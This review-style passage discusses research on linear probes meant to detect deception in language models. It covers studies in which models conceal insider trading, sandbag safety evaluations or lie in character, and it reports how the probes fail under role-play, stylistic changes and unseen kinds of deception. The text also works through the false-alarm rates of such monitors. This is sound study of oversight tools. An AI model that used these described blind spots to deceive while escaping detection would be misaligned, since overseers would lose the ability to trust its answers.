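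The test cases were more realistic. In some, a model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these. The probe also flagged some completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) had already examined the specificity of a related design. According to Natarajan and colleagues, those classifiers caught most lies but had many false positives, and were better at separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. An AUROC can't reflect false positives on fiction if the honest test cases contain no fiction.

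*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play. The researchers collected 8,916 answers by asking three models factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

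A separate test used answers where truth and compliance with the prompt conflict. For example, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. The table gives the AUROC for five of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
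|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

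With the same character prompt, the probe trained on instructions rates true answers as slightly more deceptive than false ones. It may be detecting departures from what the prompt calls for, since a flat-earther who says the earth is round is out of character. In a similar example, Natarajan and colleagues told a model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, then asked whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. On the group of questions where they noticed several such cases, the probe's AUROC was 0.374.

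The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer goes against the prompt and is also improbable. The researchers designed the data this way to remove that confusion, so the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, since the probe had seen no such characters in training. Other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the follow-up question did almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

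Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer given in character as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and exposes users to a false claim, whatever the model's reason for making it. Smith and colleagues suggest that role-play may not be deception. If they are right, a low score here doesn't show that a probe fails to detect deception, but an operator who wants to catch false statements still can't rely on that probe.

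### A change of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to give false answers. A linear probe used the activations at the last token of the answer to predict which prompt the model had received, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, formal academic and sarcastic, the average AUROC fell to 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49, from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar suggests that the largest model did worst because it follows instructions about style most faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe relied on.

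In a second experiment, he added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on those other four styles.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment, ordinary training | Second experiment, varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

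Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, because varied training brings the largest model back to 0.983. But in the second experiment, the probe without varied training already reaches 0.921. Kumar attributes this difference to the layer, since the second experiment read layer 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model instead of layer 27. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the new layer, and only the last 0.06 from the added styles. (He chose the new layer during the varied training, so varied data may have helped in that way too.)

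It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe did equally well whether or not the answer was false, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000, so it must be responding to the instruction, or to some intention the instruction produces, rather than to the falsehood of the answer. Kumar thinks the results favour simple recognition of the prompt. A probe that recognises an instruction to lie in pirate speech as well as in plain English would pass the style test without detecting any other kind of deception.

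### A change in the kind of deception

Kumar also trained and tested probes on two other kinds of deception. One dataset has conversations in which a character must deceive someone. The other comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the beliefs it states when asked neutrally. The results for the largest model are below.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
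|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe rates the honest answer as more deceptive in 85% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.85, but an analyst would need labels from MASK to know to reverse it. The analyst can't carry the sign over from another model either, because the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on MASK with the 4-billion-parameter model but 0.22 here.

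Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not improve transfer. The exact size of the failure is uncertain, however, because Kumar reports an average transfer AUROC of 0.60 for the largest model before retraining in that comparison, while the six figures in the table average 0.42.

Kumar takes two further results as evidence that deception has no single direction, but neither is convincing, and the failures of transfer are much better evidence. First, a probe that used only the first principal component of the activations reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while one that used five components exceeded 0.90. But the first component is the direction of greatest variance, which need not be the best direction for detecting deception. A linear probe with five components still combines them into one direction, as does the full probe, which had an AUROC of 0.998 or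 more. Second, he randomly flipped the signs of the differences between deceptive and honest activations, compared the variance along each component before and after, and found that no component stood out. But flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its contribution to variance around zero, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for the best instructions to train probes on, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on the standard pair of prompts, one for an honest person and one for a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. For sandbagging it was 0.518, close to chance. A language model then wrote 57 other pairs. Some targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluff or white lies, some were controls, and the rest reworded the general contrast between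 honesty and dishonesty.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because an operator wouldn't have the test results when choosing a probe. Some of the gain is luck, as it is whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy scores. To check this, the researchers repeatedly split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

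They also tested whether someone who knows the type of deception in advance could choose the right probe. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 datasets but was among the top three on only 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type therefore helps somewhat in choosing a probe, but not reliably. Several of the types may not be distinct, since the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85.

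To see which choices matter most, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and sets of tokens. In an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its sources, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7% and the training facts for 2.5%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

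Natarajan and colleagues infer that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of an answer. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers in the first model, and all the training facts were short statements. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the content more by adding questions with an order to answer wrongly. Together with other improvements, this raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. So although the 70.6% is good evidence that the instruction pair matters, it is weak evidence that the rest of the training data doesn't.

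### Choosing a subspace

Transfer can also improve without new training examples. In the example with Paris and Japan, dropping the second activation would repair the probe even if all the training statements were ordinary. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried something similar with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Two involved insider trading, where the model either reported on its trades or answered a direct question about them, and the third involved sandbagging.

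They computed the first 100 components of the role-play activations and selected a subset. They then trained a new probe that could use only the subspace spanned by the selected components, a smaller set of directions within the full space of activations.

To find out how much such a selection could achieve, the researchers started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. This search used the target's labels to choose components, but the probe's weights still came only from role-play. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. A second method used no target data. A language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. The researchers kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating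 given, in both of two runs.

| Test | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The components chosen by the language model closed 78% of the gap on the first test and 25% on the second. On the third dataset, where the probed model answers a direct question about insider trading, the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing components by their variance or by their weight in the role-play probe did not improve results as much on the two harder tests. The components that best separate honest from deceptive role-play are therefore not the ones that transfer best.

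The training data contained more transferable information than the original probe used. It is less certain that the same information helped on each target, because the search selected only five components for more than one dataset. This small overlap is slight evidence for separate kinds of deception, but it doesn't prove that the targets need different components, because a step-by-step search can pick different components that are nearly interchangeable.

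### Narrow training or several kinds of deception

The probes may fail in these cases because their training data let them rely on features such as style or obedience. If so, better data should fix the problem. Another possible explanation is that "deception" covers several different internal states, in which case no single direction will detect them all, however varied the training data.

The first explanation accounts well for probes that detect false statements. Adding negations and true answers that disobey an instruction both helped. The improved probe of von Klinski and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every character in all three models. But false statements are a fairly narrow target. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, finds that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a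 probe that perfectly detected false statements would not necessarily flag them.

A probe's recovery on unseen styles of deception is not evidence that it will recover on unseen kinds. In Kumar's style experiment, the questions, the instruction to lie and the meaning of the label stayed the same. The label's meaning does change between instructed lies and MASK. For instructed lies, it records which prompt the model received, while in MASK it records whether the model's answer contradicts its stated belief. This is a concept shift if the same activation pattern goes with "deceptive" under one label and "honest" under the other. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from how researchers label deception rather than from how models represent it.

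Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, come closer to testing unseen kinds of lie. They collected lies that models had generated themselves in 12 settings, including sandbagging, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and giving a false account of their own reasoning. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lie to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but was only 0.70–0.75 on the other half. Combining more datasets in training did not improve the score on the kinds left out. Transfer was better between similar settings, such as denying the ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose.

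This suggests that varied data alone will not solve the problem. But Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer a question, whereas a probe only reads activations, and they note that activation-based methods may do better. Their labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when a judge model reviewed them. Some of the supposed lies may have been reflexes or sincere statements in character, which a detector should not flag.

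Lies that the prompt didn't ask for are also hard to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did You Lie?*, trained 13 models to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector that used activations did much worse when the lying came from training. This would be expected if the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction.

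When a separate probe was trained on each of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, nine of the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993, so the information a probe needs is present in those nine datasets. A sharper test of the two explanations would be to train one linear probe on nine of the datasets together and test it on the tenth, holding out each dataset in turn. If the probe fitted the nine well but failed on the tenth, training on varied data would have produced a broader detector that still missed new kinds of deception. If no single linear probe could fit even the nine, that would be strong evidence that the datasets involve several states, or at least that their labels don't refer to the same thing.

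### Long texts and rare lies

Most of these tests use short answers, but an operator may want to monitor long conversations or an agent's work over many steps. A probe that scores every token then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose an answer of 2,000 tokens contains one lie of 20 tokens, and the probe gives those tokens a score of 3 and the rest an average of 0. The mean score is only 0.03. Taking the highest score instead would find the lie, but any of the 2,000 tokens in an honest answer could then raise a false alarm. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, 18% of honest answers of this length will have at least one false alarm. A threshold set on short answers would therefore be wrong for long ones.

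Activations may also change over a conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a model's representation of truth changed substantially as a conversation went on. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave gradual drift into a different character to future work.

Most deception tests contain a substantial share of deceptive answers, and the AUROC doesn't depend on that share. In use, deceptive answers may be very rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest, so there are 999 false alarms. Even if the probe catches all 100 lies, 999 of its 1,099 alarms are false, or about nine in every ten. In general,

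share of alarms that are false = f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + sπ)

where f is the false-positive rate, s is the share of deceptive answers the probe catches, and π is the share of all answers that are deceptive.

Real probes will miss some lies at that threshold. The next table estimates how many, assuming scores for honest and deceptive answers are normally distributed with equal variance. The three AUROCs are roughly Kumar's result on unseen styles and Natarajan and colleagues' averages for matched probes and for the standard probe.

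| AUROC | Lies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 72 | 999 | 93% |
| 0.80 | 13 | 999 | 99% |
| 0.69 | 5 | 999 | 99.5% |

The false-positive rate also depends on what users ask for. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the probe flags 1% of honest answers to factual questions and 30% of honest answers that are fiction or role-play. If fiction and role-play make up 5% of honest answers, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues advise operators to choose the kind of deception that concerns them most and test a probe for it on realistic examples, accepting that the probe will miss other kinds.

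A probe can still be useful for choosing which answers to examine further even if most of the answers it flags are false alarms. In the first row of the table, about 7% of flagged answers are deceptive, compared with 0.1% of all answers, and a reviewer has to read only about 1,070 of the 100,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the answers flagged by both would include about 52 deceptive ones and 10 false alarms. Two probes trained on similar instructions would probably not be independent, since both might flag the same short stories.
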